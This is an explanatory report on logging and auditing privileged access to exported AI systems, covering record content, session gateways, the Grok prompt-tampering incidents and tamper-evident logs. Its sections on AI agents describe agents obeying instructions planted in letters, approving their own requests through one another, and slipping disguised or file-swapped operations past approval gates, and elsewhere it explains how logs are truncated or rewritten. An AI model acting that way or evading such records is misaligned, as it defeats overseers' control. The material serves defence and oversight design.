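# Logging and Auditing Privileged Access to Exported AI Systems

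## Exported AI systems, the people who can change them, and what logs are for

An exported AI system is an AI model, with its software and hardware, that its developer has supplied and that runs abroad or under a foreign operator. The supplier is the company that developed or delivered the system and may still maintain it. The operator is the organisation that runs it day to day and controls the machines or accounts it runs on. Exported systems range in size from a full data centre in the Gulf to a single rack in a government building.

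Most people who use an exported AI system only send it questions and read the answers. A much smaller group can replace the model, retrain it, copy it to another machine or switch off the filters that block certain requests. These people often work for different organisations in different countries and may have little reason to trust one another. Logs, the time-ordered records of events on a computer system, are the main evidence of what they did.

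### Three export arrangements

In the simplest arrangement, the supplier keeps the whole system and sells access to it. It runs the model in a data centre abroad, and foreign customers use it over a network. Microsoft does this in the United Arab Emirates. It had built up computing power there equal to 21,500 Nvidia A100 chips before September 2025, when the US government licensed it to ship the equivalent of 60,400 more. Microsoft uses the chips to offer models from OpenAI and Anthropic as well as its own, so the company that runs the service may not be the one that trained the model.

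In advice to the US Commerce Department, the think tank IFP favours this arrangement for countries that are not close American allies. A provider that runs its own machines can check who its customers are, record how they use the computing power, and cut them off. IFP concedes in a footnote that Chinese customers can still rent the chips remotely.

Even here, several companies may share the work. SoftBank Group's *Global Tech Alliance Launches Stargate UAE* (2025) describes a plan for G42, an Emirati AI company, to build a one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi that OpenAI and Oracle would operate. According to Stan (2026), in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*, the country is now replacing the single campus with a network of smaller, hardened sites, after Iran named it as a target. More sites presumably mean more local staff who can physically reach the machines.

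Under another arrangement, the foreign operator runs the system and the supplier's engineers connect to support it. Google sells its Gemini models in roughly this form. According to Google Cloud's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API*, the customer buys, installs and maintains hardware of a type that Google has certified, while Google supplies, deploys and manages the software. But Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation* describes the same product's hardware as "Google-managed", so one would have to read the contract to learn who may physically access the servers. Singapore's Home Team Science & Technology Agency, a government body, was an early user of Google's on-premises platform (SiliconANGLE, 2025). The operator can also be a local company. Under the agreements in Microsoft's *Announcing comprehensive sovereign solutions empowering European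 organizations*, Bleu, a joint venture of Orange and Capgemini, is to run Microsoft's cloud software for the French public sector, and the SAP subsidiary Delos Cloud is to do the same in Germany.

Finally, the supplier can hand over the model weights or the hardware entirely. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever copies them can run the model elsewhere. This kind of handover happens when someone downloads an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights, or when a foreign buyer purchases AI chips. IFP objects to direct chip sales because the exporter can no longer monitor or control the hardware once it crosses the border. Chinese companies sell cabinets that bundle chips, software and open models such as DeepSeek. Huawei and iFlytek advertise one to nearly 70 countries, though IFP could not establish that they had sold any abroad.

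Some products fall between these arrangements. The air-gapped version of Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud* has no connection to the internet or to Google, and the customer's side operates it within its own perimeter. Google engineers the hardware and software but cannot see what happens there unless someone carries the records out.

The table shows who usually has custody in each arrangement. Encryption keys are the secret numbers that unscramble encrypted data, so whoever holds them decides who can read the data, even if someone else owns the disks.

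| Arrangement | Machines | Administrator accounts | Encryption keys | Log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier runs a service abroad | Supplier, or a local partner that built the site | Supplier | Supplier, unless the customer keeps its own | Supplier, which decides what the customer sees |
| Operator runs the system, supplier connects for support | Operator | Both: operator for the machines, supplier for some of the software | Operator for its data; sometimes supplier for the weights | Both hold parts |
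| Supplier hands over weights or hardware | Operator | Operator | Operator | Operator |

Contracts and technology can change individual entries. Microsoft has announced a service that lets European customers keep their encryption keys on their own hardware while Microsoft runs the cloud. Google uses confidential computing to keep customers from reading Gemini's weights on their premises, even if they own the server. This hardware technique keeps data unreadable to a machine's administrators even during processing. Google combines it with remote attestation, in which a hardware component signs a statement of which software a distant machine has loaded.

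The log column follows the administrator column closely, which is awkward, because administrators are the people whose actions the log should record.

### A ministry, a contractor and a supplier

In a hypothetical case, a ministry licenses a large language model from a foreign supplier to draft replies to citizens' letters, and runs it in its own data centre. The supplier delivers the weights, the software around them, a filter that blocks certain requests, and a system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before any user's message). The licence forbids the ministry to copy the weights to other sites or to use the model for surveillance.

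A local contractor fine-tunes the model by training it further on the ministry's old correspondence, which produces a new set of weights. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026), which invites companies to join a US export programme, calls such a firm a "local implementation partner". Applicants mostly do not have to name these partners unless the partners belong to the consortium, so the exporter's proposal may not include the firm that changes the model most.

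When something breaks, the supplier's engineers connect from abroad and repair it.

Suppose that the contractor installs a newly tuned version on a Friday. On Saturday one of the supplier's engineers connects to fix a memory fault. On Monday the system answers requests that it refused the week before. The contractor's training may have accidentally weakened the model's refusals. The engineer may have edited the system prompt for a test and forgotten to restore it. Or a ministry administrator may have switched off the filter because it annoyed the minister's office. Someone who sees only the system's answers couldn't tell which of these happened, and each party could easily blame another.

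### Privileged access

All of these people had privileged access, which lets a person or program change, copy or disable the system rather than only use it. The usual definition comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose glossary entry *privileged user* describes such a user as "authorized (and therefore, trusted)" to perform security-relevant functions that ordinary users may not perform.

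The words in brackets suit a single company, where the people who grant access are also responsible for it, but they fit an exported system badly. The ministry authorises a contractor whom the supplier may never have met, and it has to admit engineers it did not choose. Each person in the example has authority from someone but lacks the trust of at least one of the others.

Much privileged work is ordinary computer administration. The examples in CSF Tools' *03.01.07*, a copy of a NIST security requirement, include setting up accounts, installing patches, changing configuration settings and managing cryptographic keys. Other privileged actions are specific to AI systems. Editing a few lines of a system prompt can alter every answer the model gives. If someone copies the weights, the original stays in place and works as before, so a record of the copying may be the only sign of it. Programs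 can also hold privileged access, such as an updater that installs the supplier's patches overnight.

Administrators also differ in what they can access. Google Cloud's *Documentation audiences for Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped* divides them into groups. Infrastructure operators set up the hardware, install upgrades and watch security alerts. Platform administrators manage accounts, access rights and networks. Application operators look after the programs that run on top. They include the engineers who deploy machine-learning models and improve their accuracy, which is the contractor's job in the example.

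Google places compliance auditors among the platform administrators, though it warns that every organisation divides its roles differently. Under Google Cloud's *Predefined role descriptions*, platform administrators can also receive roles for viewing backups of the audit logs and for creating the storage used to restore them. Neither role lets them alter a log, but an outsider would still want to know whether the ministry's auditor reports to the people being audited.

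### Two directions of distrust

The supplier and the government that allowed the export fear what the operator might do. For example, a ministry administrator could copy the weights and pass them on. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a consensus document on AI safety research with more than 100 contributors, write that once weights are public, models spread across borders irreversibly and users can remove the safeguards fairly easily. They are writing about models that developers published on purpose, but a stolen copy would be just as hard to recall. It might also be more capable than anything free to download, since they put open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones.

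Diversion, in which chips licensed for one buyer end up with another, is a separate concern and involves hardware as much as models. The last concern is forbidden use, in which every machine stays in place but the ministry uses the system for surveillance. Records of privileged access help least here. If the model will do the forbidden work without any change to its settings, no administrator has to use privileged access, and only records of ordinary use would reveal the violation.

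Importers fear hidden access by the supplier. An engineer who connects to fix a fault might read citizens' letters or leave a way back in. IFP acknowledges that governments worry about foreign control over critical infrastructure and the leverage it gives. Importers also worry about the supplier's own government. Computing's *Microsoft has announced new 'sovereign cloud' services* points out that large US cloud companies remain subject to the CLOUD Act, which lets American authorities demand data that a US provider controls, even on servers abroad. These companies are also subject to section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets intelligence agencies compel providers to help collect the communications of foreigners outside the United States.

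In June 2025, Microsoft announced a service called Data Guardian for its European cloud. Under the plan, Microsoft staff who live in Europe approve and monitor all remote access by the company's engineers in real time. The access is recorded in a tamper-evident ledger, which means that later changes or deletions can be detected, though not prevented. A Microsoft product page lists the service as "coming soon". The service would make it much harder for a single engineer to access a system secretly. It would do less for a customer who distrusts Microsoft itself, because the European staff work for Microsoft and the company is still subject to American law. Encryption keys held by the customer help more, at least for stored data. However, a model cannot work on encrypted text, so the data must be decrypted somewhere during processing. Confidential computing tries to protect the data at that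 stage.

The ministry therefore wants a record of what the supplier's engineers do, and it can make one at the point where they enter its network. The supplier wants the same for the ministry's administrators, but an administrator can copy a disk without passing through any point the supplier can monitor.

### From logs to auditability

A log record might show that at 02:14 on Saturday an account named "repair" changed the system prompt. Google Cloud's *Audit logs overview* describes the aim of audit logs as answering "who did what, where, and when?" If three engineers share the "repair" account, the record doesn't show which of them made the change. It also doesn't show whether anyone had approved the change.

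An audit trail is a set of log records complete and connected enough for an outsider to reconstruct who did what, when and with what authority. In the example, the network gateway's log identifies the engineer who connected at 02:10, the server's log records the edit, and a repair ticket shows that the ministry approved only the repair of a memory fault. Each record alone is of little use in settling the argument, but together they show that the engineer did more than the ministry had approved.

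Monitoring means examining access as it happens, or soon after, to act on it. A ministry employee who watches the repair session can cut the connection when the engineer opens the wrong file, while an audit trail read days later can only be used to explain the damage. STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-171 v2*, a copy of an older NIST text, justifies logging privileged actions as one way to detect misuse by insiders or by outsiders who have taken over an account. Logs can also clear people of suspicion, so an engineer who touched only the memory settings has good reason to want a good record of the session.

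Traceability is the ability to follow a model or an output back to the data, changes and people that produced it. If a citizen receives an abusive letter, the ministry should be able to find out which version of the model wrote it, which correspondence the contractor trained that version on, and who deployed it.

Auditability is the degree to which an independent party can check claims about a system from evidence it can obtain and trust. Bengio and colleagues use the word in a related sense for AI agents, systems that carry out chains of actions on their own. In their sense, "authorised parties" must be able to reconstruct and verify what an agent did. With an exported system, much of the difficulty lies in who authorises those parties. The ministry could trace every letter and still refuse to show the supplier any records, which would make the system traceable for the ministry but barely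 auditable for anyone else. The ministry might have a decent reason to refuse, because logs can contain what users typed, and Bengio and colleagues note Google's warning that this makes the logs a target for attackers.

### Hashes and digital signatures

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data. SHA-256, a widely used method, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing one bit of a huge weights file gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file that matches a given hash, and blind guessing would take around 2²⁵⁶ attempts. The supplier can therefore hash the weights before shipment and the ministry can hash them on arrival; if the two values agree, the file is the same. On the troubled Monday, the ministry can hash the weights in use and compare the result with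 the hash of the contractor's Friday version. If they match, the weights are still Friday's, and the ministry can look for Saturday's changes in the system prompt or the filter. A mismatch proves only that the file differs, since proper retraining changes a hash just as sabotage does. Anyone who can swap the file may also be able to overwrite the stored hash if both are on the same machine.

A digital signature ties data to the holder of a secret key. The signer keeps this private key and gives out a linked public key. (Both differ from the encryption keys in the table, which hide data.) To sign a log record, a program computes the record's hash and combines it with the private key. Anybody with the public key can then check that the signature fits both the record and the key, and the check fails if even one character of the record has changed. Forging a signature without the private key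 is impractical, so if the contractor signs each new version of the model and the supplier signs each patch, neither can easily deny having signed them later. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed exactly those words, but not that the words are true. If the ministry's own server signs the log, an administrator who controls that server can write a false record, have the server sign it, and send it to the supplier, whose check will still pass.

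## Which privileged actions to record, and what each record must contain

Ordinary servers do not record several of the changes that matter most in an AI system, and signatures and hashes can protect only records that exist. A typical server log lists logins, commands run with administrator rights, programs that start or crash, and incoming network requests. By default, it omits who read a file and what a settings file contained before the last edit.

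NIST's SP 800-53, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, is a catalogue of numbered security controls. The full text of AC-6(9) in STIGViewer's *Log Use of Privileged Functions* is "Log the execution of privileged functions", which doesn't specify the functions. The parent control, AC-6, requires least privilege, which means giving each person no more access than the job needs. Under AU-12, which Open Security Architecture reproduces, each organisation decides which components produce records and who may select the events to record. In the running example, the ministry, the contractor and the supplier could each claim the right to make these decisions, so their contract has to assign them.

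NIST has begun adapting the catalogue to AI. Its page for *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists model weights and configuration settings among the components the new guidance will cover. (The title follows a September 2026 executive order that told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence".) In October 2026 the page listed a concept paper and a draft outline for predictive AI, but no finished controls for language models or agents. For now, anyone who wants a list of events to record has to derive it from how such systems work.

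### Where someone can change or copy the system

Besides the weights, the system prompt and the filters, a privileged user can interfere with any of several other parts that a working model depends on. Retrieval data are documents that the software looks up and adds to a user's question. Serving software passes requests to the model and returns its answers. A hypervisor splits one physical machine into several virtual ones, and firmware is the low-level code inside chips and disks that runs before the operating system starts.

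| Part | What a privileged user can do | Record to keep | What ordinary server logs leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight files | Copy, replace or delete them | Every read, copy and load, with account, destination, size and hash | Reads, and therefore copying |
| Fine-tuning jobs | Train in new behaviour or weaken refusals | Who started the job; hashes of the starting weights, training data and result; settings | What the training data contained |
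| System prompt | Alter every answer with a few words | Old and new text, editor, reviewer, time it took effect | The text, especially if it sits in a database |
| Safety filters and thresholds | Switch a filter off or make it more lenient | Old and new settings, filter version | The effect, since a lenient filter still runs normally |
| Retrieval data and tool permissions | Plant a document; let the model send email or run programs | Each document added or removed, with its origin; each permission granted | The meaning of what looks like a routine database update |
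| Serving software and its release process | Insert code between user and model; skip review | Source version, hash of the finished program, reviewer, machines running it | Whether the running program matches the reviewed code |
| Encryption keys | Export a key or let another account use it | Every use, export and grant, by key and person | Anything done elsewhere with an exported key |
| Hypervisor and firmware | Copy a running machine's memory; load altered low-level code | Memory snapshots, console sessions, firmware versions and hashes | Nearly everything, because the server's log runs above these layers |
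| Logging system | Stop it, drop event types, delete records, change the clock | Each such change, sent to another machine before it takes effect | Whatever happens after someone stops it |

An administrator can copy a large model's weights in minutes. A model with 70 billion learned numbers, at two bytes each, fills 140 gigabytes, which takes about 19 minutes to send at one gigabit per second and about two minutes at ten. Compressing the numbers to half a byte each reduces this to 35 gigabytes but lowers the model's quality somewhat. The serving software reads the whole file whenever it starts, so an administrator who uses that program's account to copy the file leaves much the same trace as a restart. A useful record therefore links each read to a particular start of the software and shows how much data left the machine.

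Fine-tuning complicates the hash comparison. Some methods leave the original weights unchanged and produce a small extra file, called an adapter, which the serving software combines with the weights when it loads the model. If the contractor uses an adapter, the model's behaviour changes but the hash of the main weights file stays the same. The record must therefore include a hash of everything the server loads.

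Filters can also weaken without appearing to fail. Many filters give each request a risk score between 0 and 1 and block requests that score above a threshold. If an administrator raises the threshold from 0.80 to 0.99, the filter still runs and passes a routine health check, but it blocks very little.

The hypervisor is harder to cover, because an administrator there can save a snapshot of a virtual machine's entire memory, including decrypted weights, without creating an entry in the log inside that virtual machine. Confidential computing can keep the snapshot unreadable, but only if the operator has enabled it.

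### The changes to Grok's instructions

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, publicly explained two unauthorised changes to the system prompt of its chatbot Grok in 2025. The first came to light in February, when a user of the social network X asked the bot who spread the most disinformation there and told it to print its instructions. One line told Grok to ignore all sources that mention Musk or Donald Trump spreading misinformation.

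In *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, Nolan (2025) reports that xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin said an employee had pushed the change without asking anyone at the company for confirmation. xAI reverted the change once users pointed it out. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a law blog, quotes Babuschkin wishing that the employee had talked to him first. The trade outlet eWeek reports that code reviewers had missed the change.

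These statements are hard to reconcile. If reviewers missed the line, the change presumably went through some review and somebody let it pass. But it is unclear what the reviewers were looking at if the employee asked nobody. Perhaps they checked changes only after release. A record of the reviewer's name and the text under review would have settled the matter.

In May, Grok began inserting remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated conversations. In an explanation printed by VentureBeat, xAI said that someone had changed the prompt of the Grok bot on X without authorisation at about 3:15 AM on 14 May. The change directed the bot to give a specific response on a political topic. This time the company said that its code review process for prompt changes "was circumvented". Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reports that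 xAI had investigated and reversed the change by 16 May.

The company announced that it would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, add checks so that employees could not modify the prompt without review, and have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock. It did not say who made the change or how it got past review. Outsiders couldn't tell whether the person had used emergency access, edited the live system directly, or approved the change alone, and each of these would require a different fix.

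On 7 July, two months after the promise to publish prompts, xAI updated code that runs before the bot, and Grok then posted Nazi references, sometimes unprompted, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. Wccftech quotes the company's finding that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model" and reports that the update was active for 16 hours. If the company's finding is right, hashes of the weights would have matched throughout.

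xAI traced the behaviour to particular instructions, one of which told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct. On his weblog that month, the independent AI researcher Simon Willison pointed out that this line did not appear in the history of prompts that xAI had published. He called the company's manual publishing process inadequate and recommended that the public copy update automatically whenever xAI deploys a new prompt.

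A collection of approved prompts shows what a company meant to run, but serving software can add text before the model receives them. It is safer to record the full instructions the model receives, which the serving software can save and hash whenever they change. Even this record has limits as an explanation of the model's behaviour. Willison relays an objection from Ian Bicking, who thought it credulous to blame a prompt for behaviour that he believed no prompt edit would produce in other companies' models. If he is right, a perfect record of the edit would show when the behaviour began but not why the model was so easily prompted into it.

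### What one record must contain

NIST control AU-3 sets the minimum content of an audit record. Tarleton State University's *AU-3* says a record must establish the type of event, when and where it happened, its source, its outcome, and the identity of any people or objects involved. STIGViewer's *Content of Audit Records* gives examples of this content, such as time stamps, network addresses, user or process identifiers, and filenames. *AU-3 Content of Audit Records* reproduces an optional addition that suggests naming the individuals behind a group account and the access rules the system applied.

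This basic list is not enough for an AI system. It leaves out who approved the action, and a filename alone can't identify which version of a system prompt was involved if the name has stayed the same through fifty versions. A good record also includes the approver, the role of the person who acted, the exact command, the object's version, and its hash before and after the action.

Timestamps need more care than they usually get. xAI dated the May change to "3:15 AM PST", but California is on daylight time in May, so the change probably happened an hour earlier than the stated time. Related NIST requirements in CSF Tools' *03.03* call for Coordinated Universal Time (UTC) or a local time with a known offset from UTC.

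Suppose that the ministry's clocks run three hours ahead of UTC. A full record of the engineer's edit on Saturday might then look like this, with the hashes shortened:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Record number | 48213 |
| Time | 6 November 2026, 23:14:09 UTC (02:14:09 on Saturday at the ministry) |
| Person | J. Lindqvist, through the shared account "repair" |
| Role | Supplier's support engineer, with full administrator rights on server 2 until 01:00 UTC |
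| Approval | Ticket 5512, from the ministry's duty administrator at 22:55 UTC: "repair memory fault" |
| Source | Gateway session 7731, opened at 23:10 UTC from the supplier's support network |
| Command | Edit and save system prompt; reload serving software |
| Object and version | System prompt for citizens' letters, version 14 to version 15 |
| Hash before | 7be1…c09d |
| Hash after | e34a…51f6 |
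| Reason given | "testing, will restore" |
| Result | Success; version 15 in use from 23:14:11 UTC |

Besides the mismatch between the approval and the command, the record suggests a mistake by the ministry, whose administrator approved a narrow repair but granted full control of the server. If no later record shows that version 14 was restored, version 15 was still in use on Monday.

To check whether the edit caused Monday's answers, the ministry could load version 14 on a separate copy of the system and resend Monday's requests. It needs the text of both versions to do this, because it can't recover the text from a hash. It should keep the texts in a separate store with tighter access, because system prompts may contain confidential instructions and commands sometimes include passwords. NIST's optional addition to AU-3 likewise suggests limiting extra information to what an audit needs.

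No single program has all the information in the table. Someone can use the session number to join the entries from the gateway, the ticket system and the store of prompts, but only if every component records it at the time. Records of failed and refused attempts should be just as detailed, since the ministry would have wanted to know about any attempt by Lindqvist to copy the weights, even one that the server refused.

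### Arranging access so that it leaves records

Giving each engineer a separate account is the cheapest improvement, because even a basic server log then shows who acted. Some equipment has only one built-in administrator account, so another system must track who is using that account.

A session gateway is a machine through which every administrator must connect. The engineer signs in to the gateway with a personal account and a second proof of identity, such as a hardware key. The gateway checks for an approved ticket, then opens the connection to the server with a password that the engineer never sees. It records the commands and often the screen. The servers must refuse administrator connections from anywhere else, because otherwise administrators could bypass the gateway and their sessions would go unrecorded.

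A gateway may record that an engineer started a program but not what the program did, so the server needs its own log. The gateway also doesn't record a technician plugging a keyboard into the machine or removing a disk, so it protects the ministry better than the supplier.

With temporary rights, an engineer has no access to the server until someone approves it for one ticket and a fixed period. Granting the rights creates a record of who asked, who agreed and for what purpose. Withdrawing a right may not end a session that is already open. In control AC-12, NIST calls for systems to end sessions automatically when conditions set by the organisation are met, such as inactivity or a certain time of day, but it allows processes to continue if the user deliberately set them to do so. An engineer could start a slow copy of the weights at 02:30 and be logged out at 04:00 while the copy carried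 on. The system should list such processes when a session closes and tie them to the same ticket.

AC-10 limits how many sessions an account may have open at once, but NIST points out that it doesn't cover one person who uses several accounts. That is another reason to record the person as well as the account name.

For the most serious actions, such as exporting weights, replacing a filter or changing the log settings, one person should propose and another approve. This is separation of duties (control AC-5). In a company the second person is usually a colleague, but for an exported system it makes sense to choose the two people from different organisations, so that the supplier has to approve any export of weights and the ministry has to approve any change by the supplier's engineers. Waiting for approval causes delays, particularly at night and across time zones.

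The Grok cases suggest that approval can fail because a reviewer misses the line that matters, as apparently happened in February, or because someone bypasses the review, as in May. Records that show what the reviewer saw help with the first problem. To prevent the second, the live system must reject any prompt without a valid approval attached.

CSF Tools' text restricts the management of logging to a subset of privileged users. If the administrator who runs the model can also choose which events to log, that person can turn off logging before doing something they want to hide. Protecting records after they are written is a separate problem, which NIST treats under control AU-9.

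If the gateway fails while the model is sending out abusive letters, somebody must still be able to stop the model. Organisations therefore keep emergency accounts that bypass the normal checks. The password might sit in a sealed envelope, or two people might each hold half. Any use should set off an alert at once, and afterwards the organisation changes the password and writes up what the person did. If staff use the account every week, it has become an ordinary way around the gateway. The server should also keep a local log of emergency access, since the fault that disabled the gateway may have disabled central logging too.

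### When the administrator is an AI agent

Suppose the supplier replaces its night-shift engineer with an AI agent that diagnoses faults from error messages and runs the repair commands itself. If the agent uses Lindqvist's account, the log will attribute its actions to Lindqvist, even if Lindqvist was not working at the time. A service account, which is an account for programs rather than people, has the same weakness as the shared "repair" account if several agents use it. In both cases, the log does not show who is answerable for the result.

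Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) reviewed 89 sources for *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*. They argue that every consequential action by an agent should be traceable to a human, limited to what that human delegated, and open to challenge afterwards. Few of the documented deployments they found reliably meet all three conditions. They divide authority into five layers: the human user, the organisation that operates the agent, the main agent, any sub-agents it starts, and the tool that carries out the action. A log that names only the last caller omits most of these layers.

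Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, argues that existing access systems usually judge a request by its most recent caller and discard the rest of the chain of callers. Tallam would record the whole chain and never let authority grow as it passes along. If C₁, C₂ and C₃ are the sets of actions open to the human, the agent and its sub-agent, the sub-agent may perform only the actions in all three sets (C₁ ∩ C₂ ∩ C₃).

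In the ministry's case, the human on duty might be allowed to restart the server, change memory settings and read error logs. The agent's account might allow all of that and copying the weights too. Under Tallam's rule, the agent still could not copy weights on that person's behalf. Without such a rule, anyone able to give the agent instructions could use its wider powers, a weakness that security researchers call the confused deputy problem.

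Those instructions don't have to come from a person. An agent reading citizens' letters while looking for a fault might find a sentence telling it to change the system prompt, and obey. Surapani and colleagues therefore want systems to track who delegated the authority for an action and where the content behind it came from. The sample record would also need the agent's name and model version, the human who assigned the task, the limits of the delegation, any sub-agents, and the material that led the agent to act. The agent's explanation might be worth keeping too, though it is weaker evidence than the command.

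Sequences of actions are harder to control than single actions. Tallam describes an agent that may read confidential material and may send data outside, but should not send data outside after reading that material. A system that judges each request separately would allow both. Tallam's software handled delegation correctly in every trial and took microseconds per decision, but the trials covered only the core of the policy engine. Tallam leaves a test with live agents to later work.

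Two-person approval can also offer less protection when both parties are programs. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) cites an industry analysis warning that agents can approve their own requests by routing them through one another. Two agents that take instructions from the same engineer add little more protection than one, so the record must name both the person responsible for the request and the person responsible for the approval.

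### An experiment with separated duties

Jing also tested how much protection dividing roles gives. The test system sits between an AI agent and a Windows computer. A planner drafts an action, and a policy gate checks it against 17 rules, then allows it, refuses it or asks a human. An executor rechecks the approval before running the action, and an auditor reviews the log on a schedule.

The benchmark has 313 cases. They consist of 54 normal tasks, 74 openly dangerous operations, 122 dangerous operations in disguise, 31 attacks on the approval process and 32 deliberate faults, such as a missing rules file. Jing calculated the main success rate from 117 of the disguised operations, because the other five contained commands that the computer would have rejected anyway. Jing compared eight versions of the system, of which these four matter most:

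| Arrangement | Disguised attacks that got through | Normal tasks wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|
| Agent acts directly | 98.3% | 0% |
| Gate checks the text of each command | 43.6% | 0% |
| All four roles | 30.8% | 0% |
| All four roles plus a sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

A sandbox is an operating system feature that restricts which files a program can change. It accounts for the whole fall from 30.8% to 7.7%, so the best figure in the table partly reflects the sandbox. The separate gate produced most of the earlier reduction. Going from that simple gate to all four roles brought a smaller gain, which Jing doesn't credit to any one feature because several changed at once.

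The 7.7% comes from a model of the sandbox's behavior. When Jing ran a subset of the attacks against the real sandbox, 5 of the 66 that gave a usable result had an effect, or 7.6%. This match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the five attacks the model predicted would succeed were not the same five that did. One real attack deleted a decoy file on another disk volume, and nothing from the sandbox indicated a breach. Stronger evidence comes from 88 attacks that Jing ran both with and without the sandbox, of which 45 more got through when it was off.

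The lost utility amounts to 6 of the 54 normal tasks. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 22%. The sandbox, not the gate, refused these tasks, because it blocked work in places where the gate allowed it. An operator could probably recover some of the loss by making the two sets of rules match.

Jing also tested simply telling a language model to seek approval before doing anything dangerous. Three models judged a sample of 150 cases, five times each, and let through between 89.8% and 100% of the disguised attacks. These figures may overstate the failure rate in practice. Jing counted a request for human approval as permission, assuming that an agent might approve itself, so a model that always asked would have scored as badly as one that never did. However, Jing applied the same rule to the gate, and the models were also inconsistent. All five of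 a model's answers agreed in only 49% to 71% of cases, depending on the model.

In tests of approvals, an early version let an agent obtain approval for a file, swap the contents and run the altered file. Two of seven such attempts deleted a decoy file. Jing then made the executor hash the file again just before running it, which raised the share of blocked attacks on approvals from 61.3% to 90.3%. Another early version let an agent reuse an old approval, until Jing made each one valid only once. An entry such as "Ticket 5512" in the sample record is therefore much stronger if it includes the hash of the exact change that the approver saw and if the approval expires after one use.

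Jing's own log lost 9.66% of its records without any warning when two programs wrote to it at the same time, and 31.32% when eight did. A lock that let only one program write at a time stopped the losses but made each write about 4.5 times slower. If a system numbers its records before writing them, as in the sample, an auditor can at least see from the gaps that records are missing.

All these results come from one Windows machine, and Jing assumed that the attacker could not modify the gate, the rules or the log. That assumption is reasonable for an agent confined to a single folder, but a ministry administrator who controls the whole server could change all three.

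## Making a log that cannot be altered unnoticed

Suppose the ministry's own administrator caused Monday's trouble by switching off the filter on Sunday evening, and the server logged the change as record number 48377. The same administrator manages the disk that holds the log, and so can delete that record and renumber the later ones before anyone investigates.

A single company usually sends every record immediately to a second machine that the administrator can't reach. With an exported system, there is no obvious place to put that machine. The ministry would control it if it were kept there, while keeping it at the supplier's would mean sending abroad a continuous record of the ministry staff's work, possibly with text from citizens' letters. Cryptographers have designed tamper-evident logs that can stay with an untrusted party. These logs are meant to expose tampering because, as Crosby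 and Wallach pointed out in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009), preventing such a party from altering or destroying its records is impractical.

### Hash chains

A hash chain makes the hash of each record depend on every record before it. If e(i) is the i-th record and H is a hash function such as SHA-256, then

h(i) = H(h(i−1), e(i))

where h(0) is a fixed starting value that everybody knows. In words, the program joins the previous hash to the new record and hashes the two together. It must first put the record into one fixed format, because a single extra space would give a different result.

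If the administrator edits record 48377, its stored hash no longer matches the record. Correcting that hash makes the next one wrong, and so on to the end of the log. The last hash, known as the tip, therefore depends on every record in the log. Kao (2026), in *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows*, proves that anyone who produced two different logs with the same tip would also have found, at some step, two different inputs with the same hash. Nobody knows how to find such inputs for SHA-256.

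However, the formula contains no secret, so after the edit the administrator can recompute all the later hashes, which takes seconds for a log of a million records. The new chain will pass every check. *Traceable World State* (2026), a paper on logs for robots, warns that an attacker who can replace the log and every outside checkpoint can do this. One hash beyond the attacker's reach is enough to expose the change. If the supplier received the tip at midnight on Sunday, the ministry can't alter an earlier record and still produce a chain that contains that value.

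A chain also can't be used to detect that its newest records are missing. If the filter change is the newest record, the administrator can delete it, and every link in the shorter chain will still fit. The administrator can do the same to everything written since the last tip was sent outside the building. A tampering experiment in *CUSTOS* (2026) used a 10,000-entry log with a hash commitment every 1,000 records. The paper claims detection only for changes made after that commitment, and only while the attacker lacks the signing key. At that interval, nearly 1,000 of the newest records can be unprotected at once.

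### Keys that the server erases

Another approach gives the server a secret and then makes it forget the secret. A message authentication code (MAC) is a short tag that a program computes from a record and a secret key. Without the key, nobody can repair the tag after changing the record. The trouble is that the server needs the key to write the log, and an administrator can read whatever the server can. Forward-secure logging limits the damage by using each key only once:

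t(i) = MAC(k(i), e(i))

k(i+1) = G(k(i)), after which the server erases k(i)

G is a one-way function, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The auditor keeps a copy of the first key, k(1), somewhere safe and can use it to derive every later key and check every tag. An intruder who takes over the server after record 48000 finds only k(48001), and can use it to forge new records but not to rewrite old ones.

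Bellare and Yee set out this idea in a 1997 report, *Forward Integrity for Secure Audit Logs*, which Kao lists among the early designs. Schneier and Kelsey's method, in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (1999), also keeps the intruder from reading earlier records.

*Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) describes two attacks on careless versions of the scheme. Some systems queue records and process them a moment later, so an intruder who gains control in that moment can alter the record of the break-in before it has a tag. The server must therefore compute each tag immediately. The second attack is truncation, which is possible if the tags are stored unencrypted beside the records. An intruder deletes the newest records and restores an older tag that matches the remaining ones. Nitro, the system that Zhao and colleagues built, keeps one running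 tag in memory that covers all records so far, and writes only encrypted copies of it to disk. An intruder can't decrypt an old copy, and so can't pass off a shortened log as complete.

Zhao and colleagues assume that nobody can recover a key once the server has overwritten it. This may not hold on a virtual machine, because a hypervisor snapshot could have preserved the old key.

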